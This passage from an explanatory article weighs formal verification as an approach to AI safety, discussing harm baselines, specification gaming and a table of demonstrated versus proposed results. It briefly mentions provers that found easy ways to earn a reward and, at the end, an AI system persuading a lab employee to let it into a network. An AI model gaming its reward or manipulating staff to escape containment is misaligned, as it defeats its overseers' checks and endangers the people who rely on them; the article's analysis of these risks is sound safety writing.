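Suppose an AI doctor chooses a treatment that leaves a patient with an outcome scored at 0.7, when another treatment would have led to 0.9. The choice counts as harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6. The verifier can apply this definition of harm perfectly, but somebody has to choose the default and score every outcome.

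Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This gives a clear baseline for some decisions, but a rescue robot that stood still while someone drowned would meet such a specification. Her programme has therefore also sought research on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks.

Even a good approximation can fail when a system optimizes against it, as with the provers that found easy ways to earn a reward. Dalrymple and colleagues try to limit this by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. For example, a car that keeps its collision risk below a set limit gains nothing by lowering the measured risk further. This reduces the incentive to exploit mistakes in the measure, but the incentive remains for a system that can't meet the limit any other way.

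They add that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal goal too. That is fair, but a developer who trains a model on an imperfect goal and then tests it doesn't usually claim a guarantee, which would require a better definition of the goal.

### What people have demonstrated so far

| Claim | Status | Evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software can withstand skilled attackers | Demonstrated | HACMS tests on real vehicles |
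| Engineers can prove that a controller is safe relative to a model | Demonstrated in known or controlled environments | Work on aircraft and self-driving cars that Dalrymple and colleagues cite |
| People can replace a neural network with proved code | Demonstrated on a toy problem | Tegmark's addition program |
| AI agents can extend proofs to power grids and supply chains | Research in progress | Ammann's programme is starting with cybersecurity |
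| Powerful chips can refuse any program without a safety proof | Proposal | Needs new hardware and a worldwide standard |
| A verifier can bound the danger of any new DNA sequence | Proposal | Nobody has an adequate biological model |
| A general-purpose AI system can carry a proof that it won't cause serious harm | Proposal | Nobody has an adequate definition of harm or model of its effects |

The HACMS result is the strongest evidence in the table, but the proofs covered only the software. They didn't show that the helicopter would stay in the air in a storm or that its pilot would make good decisions. Cybersecurity suits formal proof because much of what people want from it, such as keeping one program from reading another's memory, is a property of the computer itself.

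That makes it a sensible place for ARIA to start, and success there would be valuable even if nobody proved a chatbot harmless. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Secure computers would make it harder for an AI system to break into a laboratory's network but wouldn't stop it from persuading someone who works there to let it in.
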